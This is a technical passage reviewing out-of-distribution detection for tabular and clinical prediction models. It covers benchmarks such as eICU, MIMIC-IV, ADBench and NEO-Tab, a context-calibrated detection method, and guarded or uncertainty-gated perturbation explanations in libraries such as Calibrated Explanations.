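On the eICU splits, no combination of detector and network exceeded 61.1% for ethnicity or 51.7% for age. For splits by sex, the maximum was about 55% in eICU and 52% in MIMIC-IV. Azizmalayeri and colleagues think the variety of hospitals in eICU makes its subgroups harder to separate.

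The care unit split gave the best near-OOD results, with an AUROC of about 80%. Even there, the best detector by AUROC, a variational autoencoder, would make a poor gate because its FPR95 was 72%.

The normalizing flow's results varied the most. It was the best detector in most of the Amsterdam tests and separated eICU from MIMIC-IV perfectly, but on the care unit split it scored 31.8%, far worse than guessing. A detector's performance at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of its performance at another, which supports the advice to test detectors on local patients.

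The plain network's softmax score had an AUROC of only 13.4% when the model was trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU patients, which means it usually gave the unfamiliar patients higher confidence. The transformer didn't show this reversal. As with images, the most accurate classifier wasn't the best basis for a detector. The transformer predicted mortality best of the three networks, but the Mahalanobis distance worked better on the ResNet in both database tests.

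The poor scores on age show that a general-purpose detector can't recover the difference between the two groups from a patient's other measurements, and may not give enough weight to one decisive column among hundreds. A hospital could still stop its model from scoring patients under 70 by applying a range rule to the age column, which would separate the groups perfectly because age defines them.

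Azizmalayeri and colleagues also repeated the test with corrupted features, multiplying one feature by 10, 100 or 1,000. These are the AUROC figures for eICU.

| Detector | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 84.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| Autoencoder | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 74.4 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| Softmax baseline, transformer | 50.9 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Softmax baseline, plain network | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |

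The researchers take the weak results at a factor of 10 as evidence that detectors have a lot of room to improve, reasoning that multiplying a feature guarantees a clear difference from ordinary data. It does for a heart rate of 80, which becomes 800 and could be caught by a range rule alone. But zero stays zero whatever the factor, and a value close to zero may stay within the normal range, which may partly explain why even the best detectors levelled off at about 90%.

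### Benchmarks with hundreds of tables

Two intensive care databases can't show how detectors behave on tables in general. Research on outlier detection, which looks for odd rows such as fraudulent payments, has broader collections of datasets. The most popular one, ADBench, contains 57 datasets, and nearest neighbours does surprisingly well on it compared with much newer methods. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result is due more to the makeup of ADBench than to the strength of nearest neighbours.

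Ding and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with two recent methods that perform about as well. One uses a diffusion process to estimate how much random noise separates a case from ordinary data. Its simplest version gives the same ranking as the average squared distance to a case's nearest neighbours. The other, FoMo-0D, was pretrained on synthetic tables in which the outliers came from the same mixture of Gaussians as the ordinary rows but with a larger variance. All three methods suit outliers that look like added noise and stand out in many columns at once. They conclude that ADBench probably contains mostly outliers of this kind. A row with an odd combination of two values among a hundred ordinary ones would not stand out in many columns.

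They also found near-duplicate datasets in ADBench, some that almost any method solves and others on which most methods do little better than chance. Their replacement has 2,446 datasets. Of these, 790 contain real anomalies such as fraud or faults, 856 come from classification tables in which one class is set against the rest, and 800 are synthetic. The training data contain only ordinary rows, as they would for a safety gate.

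Even so, finding outliers differs from finding cases that a particular model can't handle. A fraud model has trained on fraudulent payments, so a typical fraud is in-distribution for it, even if it looks odd next to ordinary payments. The results of pretrained outlier detectors may not carry over to a gate either. *From Zero to Hero* tested one such detector, OutFormer, on more than 1,400 of the real datasets, but OutFormer did worse than plain nearest neighbours on the benchmark described next.

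### New entities and random splits

Deployed models constantly receive data from new customers, patients or sites, and most of these are not a reason to withhold a prediction. *CCD* uses the example of an online marketplace that sorts listings into product categories, where each seller is an entity and each category is a class. The model should still classify an ordinary pair of shoes from a new seller (a covariate shift), but the gate should stop a listing for a kind of product that was absent from the training data (an unknown class).

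Researchers usually test tabular detectors by splitting a table's rows at random. If the rows are sellers' listings, some from each seller end up in the training data and others in the test. The in-distribution test rows then resemble the training data partly because they come from the same sellers, so a detector can easily accept them. In use, the sellers would be new, and the same detector might flag all their listings.

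*CCD* measured the difference on six tasks from BeyondArena, a collection of prediction tasks for tabular foundation models. It kept the OOD rows the same and changed only the source of the ID test rows. All eight detectors had a higher AUROC when the ID test rows came from familiar entities instead of new ones. The increase ranged from 5.2 points for isolation forest to 15.8 points for the Mahalanobis distance on the model's internal features. The ranking of the detectors also changed.

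The effect can be strong enough to reverse a detector's ranking of known and unknown classes. In a tabular dataset of hand gestures, the foundation model TabPFN had a median confidence of 0.98 on known gestures by familiar people. On known gestures by new people it was 0.51, lower than the 0.76 for the unknown gesture. A gate based on confidence would therefore reject known gestures by new people before it rejected the unknown gesture. Confidence had an AUROC of 17.7%, while distance to the training rows reached 86.7%.

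Some researchers also rescale the scores within each test batch, which hides the problem further and is impossible for a gate that handles one case at a time. An unbiased detector would have a 50% probability of scoring an ID row from a new entity higher than an ID row from a familiar one. For nearest neighbours, this probability was 14.1 points away from 50% before rescaling and 2.1 points away after.

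Random splits also undermine the conformal bound on false alarms. Randomly chosen calibration rows come from sellers already in the training data, so a threshold that rejects 1% of them may reject far more of a new seller's listings.

In NEO-Tab, a new benchmark, every test row comes from a new entity or a later period, whether its class is known or unknown. The benchmark contains 14 tables, each with at least three classes, a requirement that excludes models that predict only death or survival. In each table, the smallest class with at least 30 rows serves as the unknown class and never appears in the training data.

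### Why confidence measures familiarity

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN read the context, the table's labelled rows, each time they make a prediction. *CCD* offers a simplified model of this process, in which each context row votes for its own class and nearer rows have more weight:

p(y | x) = (α · π_y + B_y) / (α + B)

Here B_y is the total weight of the context rows in class y, B is the total weight of all context rows, π_y is the prior probability of class y, and α is the strength of that prior. A row's weight falls towards zero as its distance from x grows.

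Suppose there are four equally likely categories and α is 1. A listing close to nine shoe listings, each with a weight of 1, gets a probability of (0.25 + 9)/10, or 92.5%, of being shoes. If a listing is so far from all the others that their total weight is only 0.1, the probability is 0.35/1.1, or 32%, even if all of that weight belongs to shoes. This is not much more than the 25% the model would give without any data. The result is the same whether the listing is a pair of shoes from an unusual seller or a product the model has never seen.

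This is the opposite of how a ReLU network behaves far from its training data. In the simplified model, low confidence indicates an unfamiliar case, but it can't show whether the entity or the class is unfamiliar.

The experiments support this only in part. The foundation models TabPFN, TabICLv2 and TabDPT lost 8.5 to 9.2 points of softmax AUROC when the known-class rows came from new entities. Two models trained in the usual way lost less. CatBoost, which uses decision trees, lost 5.1 points, and TabM, a neural network, lost 2.1. On three tables, however, rows far from the context received higher confidence, a pattern the simplified model can't produce, and TabPFN's softmax AUROC was only 13–23%.

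### How context-calibrated detection works

An entity is new to the model if it is missing from the context, so a designer can make a familiar entity new by removing it. If the designer removes all of a seller's listings from the context, the model scores them as it would a new seller's. *CCD* proposes context-calibrated detection, which uses such removals to learn how examples of known classes normally score when they come from new entities. The method needs no OOD examples and leaves the foundation model unchanged.

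1. It divides the entities in the context into up to five groups, removes one group at a time and scores the removed rows using the rest. It does the same with random sets of rows, to see how familiar entities score. For data ordered in time, it removes blocks of time instead.
2. It uses the scores of the removed groups as a reference for each kind of score. A new case's score becomes a percentile of the reference and then a position on a standard normal curve. For example, a distance greater than 97.7% of the reference distances becomes +2.
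3. It measures three distances from the case to the context: the average distance to the ten nearest rows, the same distance using only the directions that best separate the known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance on the foundation model's internal features.
4. It combines the three, giving less weight to any distance that is biased for or against new entities. If S is the estimated probability that a new entity's row scores higher than a familiar one's, the weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − 0.5|. A distance with S = 0.5 gets full weight, and one with S = 0.8 gets 40% of that. The result, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, is v.
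5. It puts the model's confidence on the same scale, as u, where high values mean low confidence. It also calculates a, the share of removed rows for which the confidence stayed above 0.9.
6. The final OOD score is (v + a · u)/(1 + a).

The weight a matters when distance and confidence disagree. Suppose a case lies far from the context, with v = 2, but the model is fairly confident, with u = −1. If confidence usually stays high for new entities, a might be 0.8, and the final score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. If confidence usually drops sharply for them, a might be 0.1, and the score is 1.9/1.1, or 1.73, determined almost entirely by distance.

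Confidence can detect unknown classes only if it stays high for known ones. Suppose it is above 0.9 for 60% of known-class rows from new entities and below 0.9 for 70% of unknown-class rows. The AUROC is the probability that a random known-class row has higher confidence than a random unknown-class row. This always happens when the known-class row is above 0.9 and the unknown-class row is below it, so the AUROC is at least 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. It never happens when the known-class row is below 0.9 and the unknown-class row is above it, so the AUROC is at most 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88%. When new entities lower the confidence for known classes, fewer known-class rows are above 0.9 and both limits fall.

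Since a is at most 1, the distances have at least half of the total weight. A variant that could shift all the weight to confidence had a mean AUROC 2.4 points lower.

A distance measured only along directions that separate the known classes ignores irrelevant differences between sellers, such as how they format their listings. However, it also cannot detect an unknown class that differs only in the ignored columns. The method therefore also uses the full distance, although removing it did not change the average AUROC in the experiments.

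### Results on new entities

The researchers designed the method on one set of trials and tested it on held-out entities. The table gives percentages for 8 of the 17 detectors, averaged over the 14 data tables except in the last column.

| Detector | AUROC, new entities | AUROC, random split | FPR95, new entities | Lowest AUROC on any table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-calibrated detection | 81.8 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 48.8 |
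| TabPFN's unsupervised outlier score | 74.9 | – | 54.9 | 34.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned | 74.4 | 75.2 | 64.8 | 47.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.2 | 78.6 | 59.1 | 48.5 |
| Mahalanobis on internal features | 73.6 | 85.6 | 59.9 | 50.6 |
| Isolation forest | 70.5 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 41.4 |
| OutFormer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 46.4 |
| Softmax baseline | 56.6 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 13.1 |

Tuned nearest neighbours uses the number of neighbours that makes it least sensitive to new entities, so it is a fair comparison. Context-calibrated detection beat it on 12 of the 14 tables. Among the older methods, the Mahalanobis distance on internal features is 7 points ahead of plain nearest neighbours on a random split, but slightly behind on new entities.

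The new method's lead is less certain against TabPFN's unsupervised score, which has the best average among the older methods. The difference of 6.9 points wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, partly because 14 tables are few for such a test. The results also depend on which class is treated as unknown. When the researchers used the second-smallest class, the new method's mean AUROC was only 68.9%, though still higher than the 64.1% for tuned nearest neighbours.

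An FPR95 of 50.3% is too high for most gates, because the gate would stop about half of the ordinary rows or pass about half of the unknown-class rows, depending on the FPR95 convention. On one table, the method did no better than chance.

The method also needs training data from several entities, and future entities must differ from these in much the same way as these differ from each other. A company with hundreds of sellers can probably meet both conditions. The Rotterdam hospital has only its own records, so it couldn't use the method to learn how patients from other hospitals score. It could hold out individual patients or years, but neither would show what records look like from a hospital with different treatments.

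### Whether a demographic split is a fair test

NEO-Tab and the medical benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag a new group. Ulmer et al. and Azizmalayeri et al. count a withheld patient group as OOD, so they penalize a detector for accepting those patients. In NEO-Tab, a detector should accept rows from a new group as long as their class is known. A detector could therefore score poorly on the age split because it ignores harmless differences between people.

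The tests between databases show that a high AUROC can be misleading. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted MIMIC-III and eICU together, the data hardly overlapped, but models trained on one database predicted mortality well on the other. A gate that separated the databases perfectly would have rejected nearly every patient from the other database and withheld many useful predictions. Some of the difference may come from how the hospitals' devices scale their measurements. A hospital would want to know about that, but it could correct the scaling once instead of rejecting patients one by one.

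Other groups seem to need a gate. For emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, the AUROC of the mortality predictions was 71–74%, compared with about 85% for patients overall. The detectors were barely better than chance at recognising these patients, so the models would have made worse predictions without warning. This doesn't prove that the lack of such patients in the training data caused the errors, because emergency outcomes may be harder for any model to predict.

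Lu and Ishwaran offer a way to state the issue more precisely. They assume that the outcome depends on the inputs only through some set of columns S, so that

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X_S)

Suppose age is outside S because it affects mortality only through measurements such as blood pressure and lactate. If younger patients had the same range of values, a model trained on patients over 70 could be reliable for a 40-year-old. But the equation describes the training population, so we can't tell from records of patients over 70 whether a given lactate level carries the same risk at 40.

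Researchers who build these benchmarks have the missing records, so they could train one model with the younger patients and one without them, then compare the two models' errors on younger patients. If the errors were about the same, a detector would be right to pass the group. If the model trained without them did clearly worse, the split would be a fair test. Better still, researchers could report how much a gate reduces the model's errors at a given rate of refusal, since that is its purpose.

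Zadorozhny and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by testing on excluded patients. Predicting readmission makes little sense for a patient who is on a ventilator and days away from discharge, so a gate should block the prediction even if the model is accurate. Being younger than the other patients would not by itself justify blocking an accurate prediction.

NEO-Tab's rule that new groups should pass also has limits. It works for product categories because a product's category doesn't depend on who sells it, but risk can change with the hospital even when the possible outcomes stay the same. The Amsterdam heart patients came from a new hospital and had only familiar outcomes, yet the Rotterdam model estimated their average risk at nearly three times the actual rate. A detector trained to ignore differences between hospitals might have accepted those predictions.

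## Explanation tools that check for unusual inputs

Many risk models come with feature attributions, so a doctor can see which measurements raised or lowered a prediction. An attribution describes what the model did, even when the model was wrong. SHAP's attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction. If the Rotterdam model overestimates a heart surgery patient's risk, SHAP divides the overestimate among albumin, oxygen therapy and the other features, and the doctor would see plausible reasons for a wrong prediction. In a model built from decision trees, heart surgery itself would get an attribution of zero, because the trees never used that column.

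### Impossible copies of ordinary patients

Explanations can also fail for an ordinary patient, because SHAP and LIME query the model on altered copies of the patient's data. In the earlier blood pressure example, patient 2 had 110/76 and patient 5 had 125/88. To explain patient 2's risk by comparison with patient 5, SHAP needs a prediction for each patient and for each of the two ways of mixing their values. One of the mixtures is 110/88, the combination that no training patient resembled. The table gives invented predictions from two models.

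| Systolic | Diastolic | Gap | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 76 | 34 | 4% | 4% |
| 125 | 88 | 37 | 8% | 8% |
| 110 | 88 | 22 | 6% | 30% |
| 125 | 76 | 49 | 6% | 6% |

In the training data, systolic pressure exceeded diastolic pressure by 34 to 46, so both mixtures are out of distribution. The SHAP value for systolic pressure is the average change in risk when it goes from 125 to 110, once with diastolic pressure at 88 and once at 76. For model A, this is ((6 − 8) + (4 − 6))/2, or −2 percentage points, and the value for diastolic pressure is also −2. For model B, the values are +10 points for systolic pressure and −14 for diastolic. The two models make the same predictions for both real patients, and the training data can't show which is right about 110/88. Querying a model on such mixtures can therefore make an explanation misleading even when the prediction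 is sound.

The number of mixtures doubles with every added feature. With ten features and one comparison patient there are 1,024 combinations, and only two of them are certain to describe a real person. (In practice, SHAP samples the combinations and averages over many comparison patients.)

Real models do become less reliable on such copies. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) tested three image classifiers on photographs with some pixels replaced by zeros. The more pixels were replaced, the further the classifiers' predicted probabilities tended to be from their actual accuracy.

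### Refusing, discarding and down-weighting

The simplest remedy is to run a detector on the case first and refuse to explain it if the score is too high. Other gates use the model's uncertainty or users' ratings of earlier explanations. The detector would stop the explanation for the heart surgery patient if it flagged the case as unusual, but it does nothing about impossible copies of ordinary patients.

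A tool can instead score every perturbed copy and discard the unusual ones. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that a threshold treats all the copies on one side of it alike, and that users may find it hard to set. Discarding can also leave too few copies for a full explanation. In the blood pressure example, it would remove both mixtures. The remaining predictions show that patient 2's risk is 4 points lower than patient 5's, but not how much of that difference to attribute to each pressure. Leaving the difference undivided may be appropriate, since the training data contain little evidence on how to divide it.

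Qiu and colleagues prefer to keep every copy and reduce the influence of the unusual ones. They give each copy an inlier score s between 0 and 1, which stands in for the probability that the copy is in-distribution, and multiply the model's output by it:

adjusted output = s · p(class | copy)

The score is based on how closely the copy's internal features match the nearest class, scaled so that the original image gets 1 and an entirely grey image gets 0. Other copies fall in between. If the similarity is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for grey and 0.5 for a copy, the copy's score is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.5. A class probability of 90% on that copy counts as 45%. Qiu and colleagues added this to three explanation methods, including LIME, and report clear improvements on images in both computed measures and tests with people. They expect the approach to work for tables too, but a table has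 no obvious equivalent of a grey image.

Inlier scores are relative to the original image, so that image gets a 1 however unusual it is. Down-weighting unusual copies therefore can't replace a check on the original image. Multiplying the model's output by the inlier score can also distort methods that measure how far the probability falls when they cover part of an image. If the model gives 90% before and after, but the covered copy has an inlier score of 0.5, the adjusted output falls from 90% to 45%, and the covered part looks important although the prediction didn't change. Using the inlier score as a weight in an average would avoid this, because unusual copies would count for less.

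Decker and colleagues keep all the copies and correct the model's probabilities on them. Their method, ReCalX, sorts the copies into ten groups by the share of features replaced and divides the logits in each group by a temperature fitted to that group. This changes the model's confidence but not its predicted class. For the three image classifiers, the largest calibration error fell by 85% to 96%, and the explanations more closely matched the parts of each image that people consider important.

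One temperature per group can't distinguish a possible copy from an impossible one if both have the same number of replaced features. Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on the average squared error of the attributions, but it guarantees little about any single explanation. At 95% probability the bound is never below 4.9, and SHAP attributions of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error can't exceed 4. The measured improvements are better evidence for the method than the bound. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), a later paper on the same method, adds the requirement that recalibration preserve the information in the model's output, so that the explanation still describes the original model.

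### How guarded mode works

Calibrated Explanations is an open-source Python library that explains predictions from tabular models and attaches an uncertainty interval to each. A factual explanation shows how the case's current values affect the prediction, and an alternative explanation shows how the prediction would change if a feature had a different value. Both rely on perturbed copies of the case, and the library's optional guarded mode discards copies that are unusual. The library's *Guarded explanations* and its code reference, *calibrated_explanations.core.CalibratedExplainer*, describe the steps.

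1. The user trains the model on one part of the data and holds out another part as the calibration set. The library's *Guarded explanations quickstart* uses 60% of a breast cancer dataset for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.
2. The library divides each numerical feature into candidate intervals, such as "30 < age ≤ 50". A small decision tree with at most three levels chooses the cuts, so a feature has at most eight intervals. For a categorical feature, each category is a candidate.
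3. It picks a representative value for each interval. If the interval contains few calibration cases, this is their median. If it contains many, the library uses two values, the 10th and 90th percentiles. It tests categories directly.
4. It copies the case and replaces one feature with the representative value, leaving all the others unchanged.
5. It measures the distance from the copy to its nearest neighbours in the calibration set.
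6. It turns the distance into a conformal p-value and keeps the interval if the p-value is at least 0.1, the default level.
7. It removes the other intervals from the explanation. If the user asks for it, the library also merges neighbouring intervals that passed.
8. It keeps an audit record of how many intervals it tested, accepted, removed and finally showed, for each case and for the whole batch.

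For patient 2, the guard might test a diastolic interval with a representative value of 88. The copy would have a blood pressure of 110/88. With enough calibration patients like those in the example, the guard should remove the interval, so the doctor would not see a claim about what the patient's risk would be at 110/88.

An earlier version of the guard rescaled every feature to the same range before measuring distances, but the current version does so only on request. Without rescaling, the distances depend on the choice of units, so a user who hasn't already standardised the table should turn rescaling on.

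The guard's default level of 0.1 is best treated as a setting to adjust by experiment, because it doesn't mean that the guard wrongly removes exactly 10% of plausible intervals. The conformal bound covers new cases drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, but the library constructs its copies deliberately. *CONFEX* (2025), which presents a method for finding the changes that would alter a prediction, identifies the same problem: constructed cases may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases, in which case the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to them.

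### How the guard can miss an unusual case

The guard tests copies of the case but not the case itself, a limit clearly described in the library's documentation. If one feature makes the case unusual, a copy with that feature replaced is no longer unusual.

For example, suppose a model's only feature is systolic pressure, and 25 calibration patients have pressures of 96, 98, 100 and so on up to 144. The score is the distance to the nearest calibration patient, and each calibration patient is 2 away from the nearest other one. A new patient arrives with a pressure of 240, which could be an emergency or a faulty reading. The library divides pressure into three intervals, "up to 112", "112 to 128" and "above 128", with medians of 104, 121 and 137. It makes three copies of the patient, replacing the 240 with a different median in each. Every copy is within 1 of a calibration patient, so each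 has a p-value of 26/26, or 1, and the guard keeps all three intervals.

The result would be the same for a pressure of 24,000. The explanation can include the rule "systolic pressure above 128", which is true of the patient, but the guard tested that rule only at a pressure of 137.

With two features, the guard detects part of the problem. Suppose the 25 calibration patients now cover every combination of five systolic pressures (100, 110, 120, 130, 140) and five heart rates (60, 70, 80, 90, 100). Each patient is a distance of 10 from its nearest neighbour. The new patient has a systolic pressure of 240 and an ordinary heart rate of 83. The library divides each feature into three intervals and again uses the median of each interval.

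| Record tested | Systolic | Heart rate | Distance | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, systolic replaced | 105 | 83 | 5.8 | 1.00 | keep |
| Copy, systolic replaced | 120 | 83 | 3.0 | 1.00 | keep |
| Copy, systolic replaced | 135 | 83 | 5.8 | 1.00 | keep |
| Copy, heart rate replaced | 240 | 65 | 100.1 | 0.04 | remove |
| Copy, heart rate replaced | 240 | 80 | 100.0 | 0.04 | remove |
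| Copy, heart rate replaced | 240 | 95 | 100.1 | 0.04 | remove |
| The patient's own record | 240 | 83 | 100.0 | 0.04 | not tested by the guard |

The guard removes the copies that test heart rate, because they still contain the systolic pressure of 240. It keeps the copies that test systolic pressure, the one value that is wrong or dangerous. A doctor would see a shorter explanation than normal, with nothing to show that the patient is unusual.

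The audit record hints at the problem because it shows that half of the intervals are missing. When one of a patient's 30 features has an extreme value, the copies that replace any of the other 29 all keep that value. If it is extreme enough to affect the distance, the guard should remove most of the intervals. The record also counts cases that lost every interval, but not this patient, because the systolic copies passed. A hospital that raised an alarm only when every interval was gone would therefore catch patients with two extreme values but miss those with one. The share of intervals removed for each patient would be a better warning sign.

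The direct solution is to test the patient's own record, the last row of the table. The developer has to do this by calling a separate library function, `is_conforming`. At the 0.1 level, the test rejects the record in the two-feature example, which has a p-value of 0.04, and the single pressure of 240, which is 96 away from the nearest calibration patient. The developer's program can then refuse to explain the case or warn the doctor. The test would also reject about one ordinary patient in ten at that level, so a hospital may want a lower level for this check than for the copies.

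### The reject policy and what the user sees

The library also has a reject policy that can withhold predictions or explanations, but it uses the model's probabilities, not the case's distance from the data. It computes a prediction set for each case, containing every outcome the conformal test can't rule out. It accepts cases with exactly one outcome in the set and rejects the rest. According to the library's *Reject Policy Guide*, a set with several outcomes counts as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty.

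The word "novelty" is misleading here because a patient can count as novel even when their measurements are entirely familiar. The default score for an outcome is 1 minus the probability the model gives it. Suppose a mortality model gave the actual outcome a probability of 50% or less for 8 of 99 calibration patients. A new patient with a 50% predicted risk then has a p-value of 9/100, or 0.09, for both death and survival. At 95% confidence, the test rules out outcomes with p-values below 0.05, so both outcomes stay in the prediction set and the patient counts as ambiguous. At 90% confidence, the limit is 0.10, so the set is empty and the same patient counts as novel.

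A patient unlike any in the training data can easily pass this test. If the model gives that patient a 99.9% probability of survival, the set will usually contain only survival, and the policy will accept the case. *CONFEX* found a similar weakness in searches for an altered case with only one outcome in its set. The search could end in a region with no data nearby, because the model was confident there too. The library offers a second score that adds the width of the model's probability interval, but this width depends on how many calibration cases had similar predictions, and those cases may not have similar measurements.

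A developer can choose among four policies for explanations.

| Policy | Accepted cases | Refused cases |
|---|---|---|
| NONE (the default) | No check, so the library explains every case | No check, so the library explains every case |
| FLAG | Explained | Explained, with a mark |
| ONLY_ACCEPTED | Explained | Left out |
| ONLY_REJECTED | Left out | Explained, for a person to review |

The library passes its results to another program, which determines what a doctor sees. Under FLAG, the doctor could see the usual explanation with a warning. Under ONLY_ACCEPTED, the list of explanations leaves out refused patients, so it is empty if every patient is refused. The program has to show a message for these patients, such as "no explanation available", and could add the reason the library recorded, either ambiguity or an empty set.

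The list of explanations omits patients the policy refuses, so the entries after them move up. If the policy refuses the second of five patients, the second explanation in the list belongs to the third patient. The library supplies the original positions, but a program that doesn't use them could show a doctor the wrong patient's explanation. A program also has to check whether the policy ran. If the policy's setup fails, the library can still return results and record the failure in the accompanying data, so a program that doesn't check that record would present unchecked explanations as if they had passed.

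For a model that predicts a number, such as length of stay, the policy works only after the user sets a threshold. If the threshold is seven days, the policy rejects patients when the model is uncertain whether they will stay less than seven days. It may accept a patient whose predicted stay is badly wrong if the model is confident about which side of the threshold the stay falls on.

A developer can use the guard and the reject policy in the same call, but raising the confidence setting makes the guard remove fewer intervals while generally making the policy refuse more cases. Even with both in use, the patient with a pressure of 240 would still get an explanation if the model is confident, because the case passes the policy and the guard keeps three of the six intervals. Only the separate check on the patient's own record would stop the explanation.

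### Stated limits and published evaluation

The library's documentation describes the limits of guarded mode. An interval can pass the test at one or two representative values and still contain values that would fail. Wrong removals can exceed the chosen level, especially for wide intervals whose representative value lies near the edge of the data. An explanation also describes how the model's prediction responds to a change, which may differ from what happens to a patient. If the model predicts a lower risk at a higher albumin level, giving the patient albumin may not lower the risk.

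According to the library's *Calibrated interval semantics*, the uncertainty intervals carry no guarantee after drift or any other shift in the data, and may not transfer from one setting to another. A hospital that applied the Rotterdam model in Amsterdam would lose the guarantee for both the guard and the intervals, since both depend on calibration cases from Rotterdam. Recalibrating on Amsterdam patients could restore it, but the library requires the guard and the predictions to use the same calibration features, and stops with an error if they differ.

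Even for ordinary cases, calibration may not extend to the perturbed copies. Decker and colleagues argue that reliable explanations need the probabilities to be right on those copies as well as on unaltered cases. The library calibrates on real, unaltered cases. Calibration is more likely to hold for copies that resemble those cases, which is a good reason to use the guard, but this assumption still needs testing.

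The published evidence mostly concerns the library's standard mode. Löfström (2023) extended the method to regression and described its explanations as fast, reliable, stable and robust, but that work predates the guard. Decker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Löfström and colleagues as early evidence that calibration can help explanations. The library's source code still labels the guard experimental, and no published study appears to compare guarded and standard explanations.

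Such a comparison would need a suitable measure of explanation quality. One common measure, faithfulness, is how far the prediction changes when the features that an explanation marks as important are removed. Qiu and colleagues point out that removing features also creates out-of-distribution inputs, which biases the measure. An explanation could score well by correctly describing how the model behaves on impossible patients, which the guard is meant to exclude. A fairer test would use simulated patients whose true risk is known for every possible combination of values, and compare how well explanations with and without the guard match the real effect of each change.

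## Experiments on withholding unreliable explanations

Guarded mode in Calibrated Explanations removes individual parts of an explanation. Researchers have tested simpler gates that withhold the whole explanation when they predict it will be unreliable. One of these gates also withholds the prediction.

### The model's uncertainty as a gate

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) use epistemic uncertainty to decide which predictions to explain. In a random forest, they measure it as the variance of the trees' predictions. Suppose a forest predicts a 50% risk of death for a patient. If every tree predicts 50%, the variance is zero, even though the patient's outcome is uncertain. If half of the trees predict 0% and the other half 100%, the variance is 0.25, the maximum. They withhold the explanation when the variance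 reaches a threshold.

The researchers tested withholding unreliable explanations on four public datasets. In Wine Quality, the models use 11 chemical measurements to predict whether a wine scored high or low. In Dry Bean and Rice, they distinguish seven varieties of bean and two of rice, and in Ecoli they predict where proteins are located within a cell. The five models were logistic regression, a random forest, a small neural network, and two models that build trees in sequence, LightGBM and CatBoost. The last two have no measure of epistemic uncertainty that is quick to compute, so the researchers used the uncertainty of a separate random forest instead. They warn that this may make the gate unreliable wherever the forest and the other model disagree.

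The main outcome was stability. The researchers explained a case, added a little random noise to its features, explained it again, and compared the two rankings of features by importance. Their measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

An explanation counted as stable if τ was at least 0.7, so the noise could reverse at most 15% of the feature pairs. Wine Quality has 11 features and therefore 55 pairs, of which the noise could reverse at most 8, giving a τ of (47 − 8)/55, or 0.71.

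In nearly every combination of dataset, model and explanation method, average uncertainty rose and average stability fell as the researchers added more noise. These trends alone are weak evidence for a gate, because noise could cause both even if uncertainty doesn't identify which individual explanations are unstable. The researchers therefore also sorted the cases in the three larger datasets into thirds by the random forest's uncertainty, and explained 50 cases from each third with SHAP. Explanations were much less stable in the most uncertain third than in the other two.

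### How much the gate improves stability

To test the gate itself, the researchers took 500 cases from each of these datasets and added ten levels of noise, from 2% to 20% of each feature's standard deviation. The model was again a random forest, and the explanations came from SHAP. The table shows the percentage of the remaining explanations that were stable.

| Share withheld | Wine | Bean | Rice |
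|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 81 | 88 |
| 10% | 64.8 | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| 30% | 68.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| 50% | 73.5 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 70% | 78.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 93.2 | 100 | 100 |

The paper doesn't report the figures in the first row, but they can be calculated from its precision and recall. When the gate withheld half of the Wine explanations, 73.5% of the remaining ones were stable (the precision), and these made up 57% of all the stable explanations (the recall). Without a gate, the share of stable explanations was therefore 0.735 × 0.5/0.57, or 64%.

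On Wine, withholding half of the explanations raised the stable share by only nine points, and withholding the most uncertain 10% was hardly better than withholding 10% at random. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to subjective quality scores, which make the model similarly uncertain about most wines. Relative to its average, the forest's uncertainty varied about three times as much on Bean and Rice as on Wine. The researchers suggest checking this variation to judge whether uncertainty can separate good explanations from bad ones.

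On Bean and Rice, the gate removed nearly all the unstable explanations, but at the 50% setting it also removed many stable ones. By the same calculation, 63% of the withheld Bean explanations and 75% of the withheld Rice explanations were stable. A lower setting withholds fewer stable explanations. At 10%, only about one in ten of the withheld Bean explanations was stable.

The results were weaker for the neural network with LIME. Withholding half of the explanations raised the average τ from 0.635 to 0.692 on Bean and from 0.751 to 0.811 on Rice, but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.725 on Wine. Measuring the network's uncertainty took 50 runs of the model and a LIME explanation took 5,000, so the gate needed 51% of the computation required to explain every prediction (50/5,000 + 0.5). Explaining a random half of the wines would have saved as much computation, probably with slightly more stable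 explanations.

The added noise is also a poor substitute for unusual cases. It typically moves each feature by no more than a fifth of a standard deviation, which simulates measurement error better than it simulates a new kind of patient. A random forest trained in Rotterdam would not use the heart surgery column, so its trees would give conflicting predictions for a heart surgery patient only if the other measurements were unusual too. The explanation could also be stable, because noise wouldn't change the zero attribution for heart surgery.

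### Stable, faithful and right

Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether explanations of low-uncertainty cases were more faithful to the model. They replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the prediction moved in log-odds. The prediction moved further for low-uncertainty cases, which they read as a sign that SHAP had found the features that mattered to the model.

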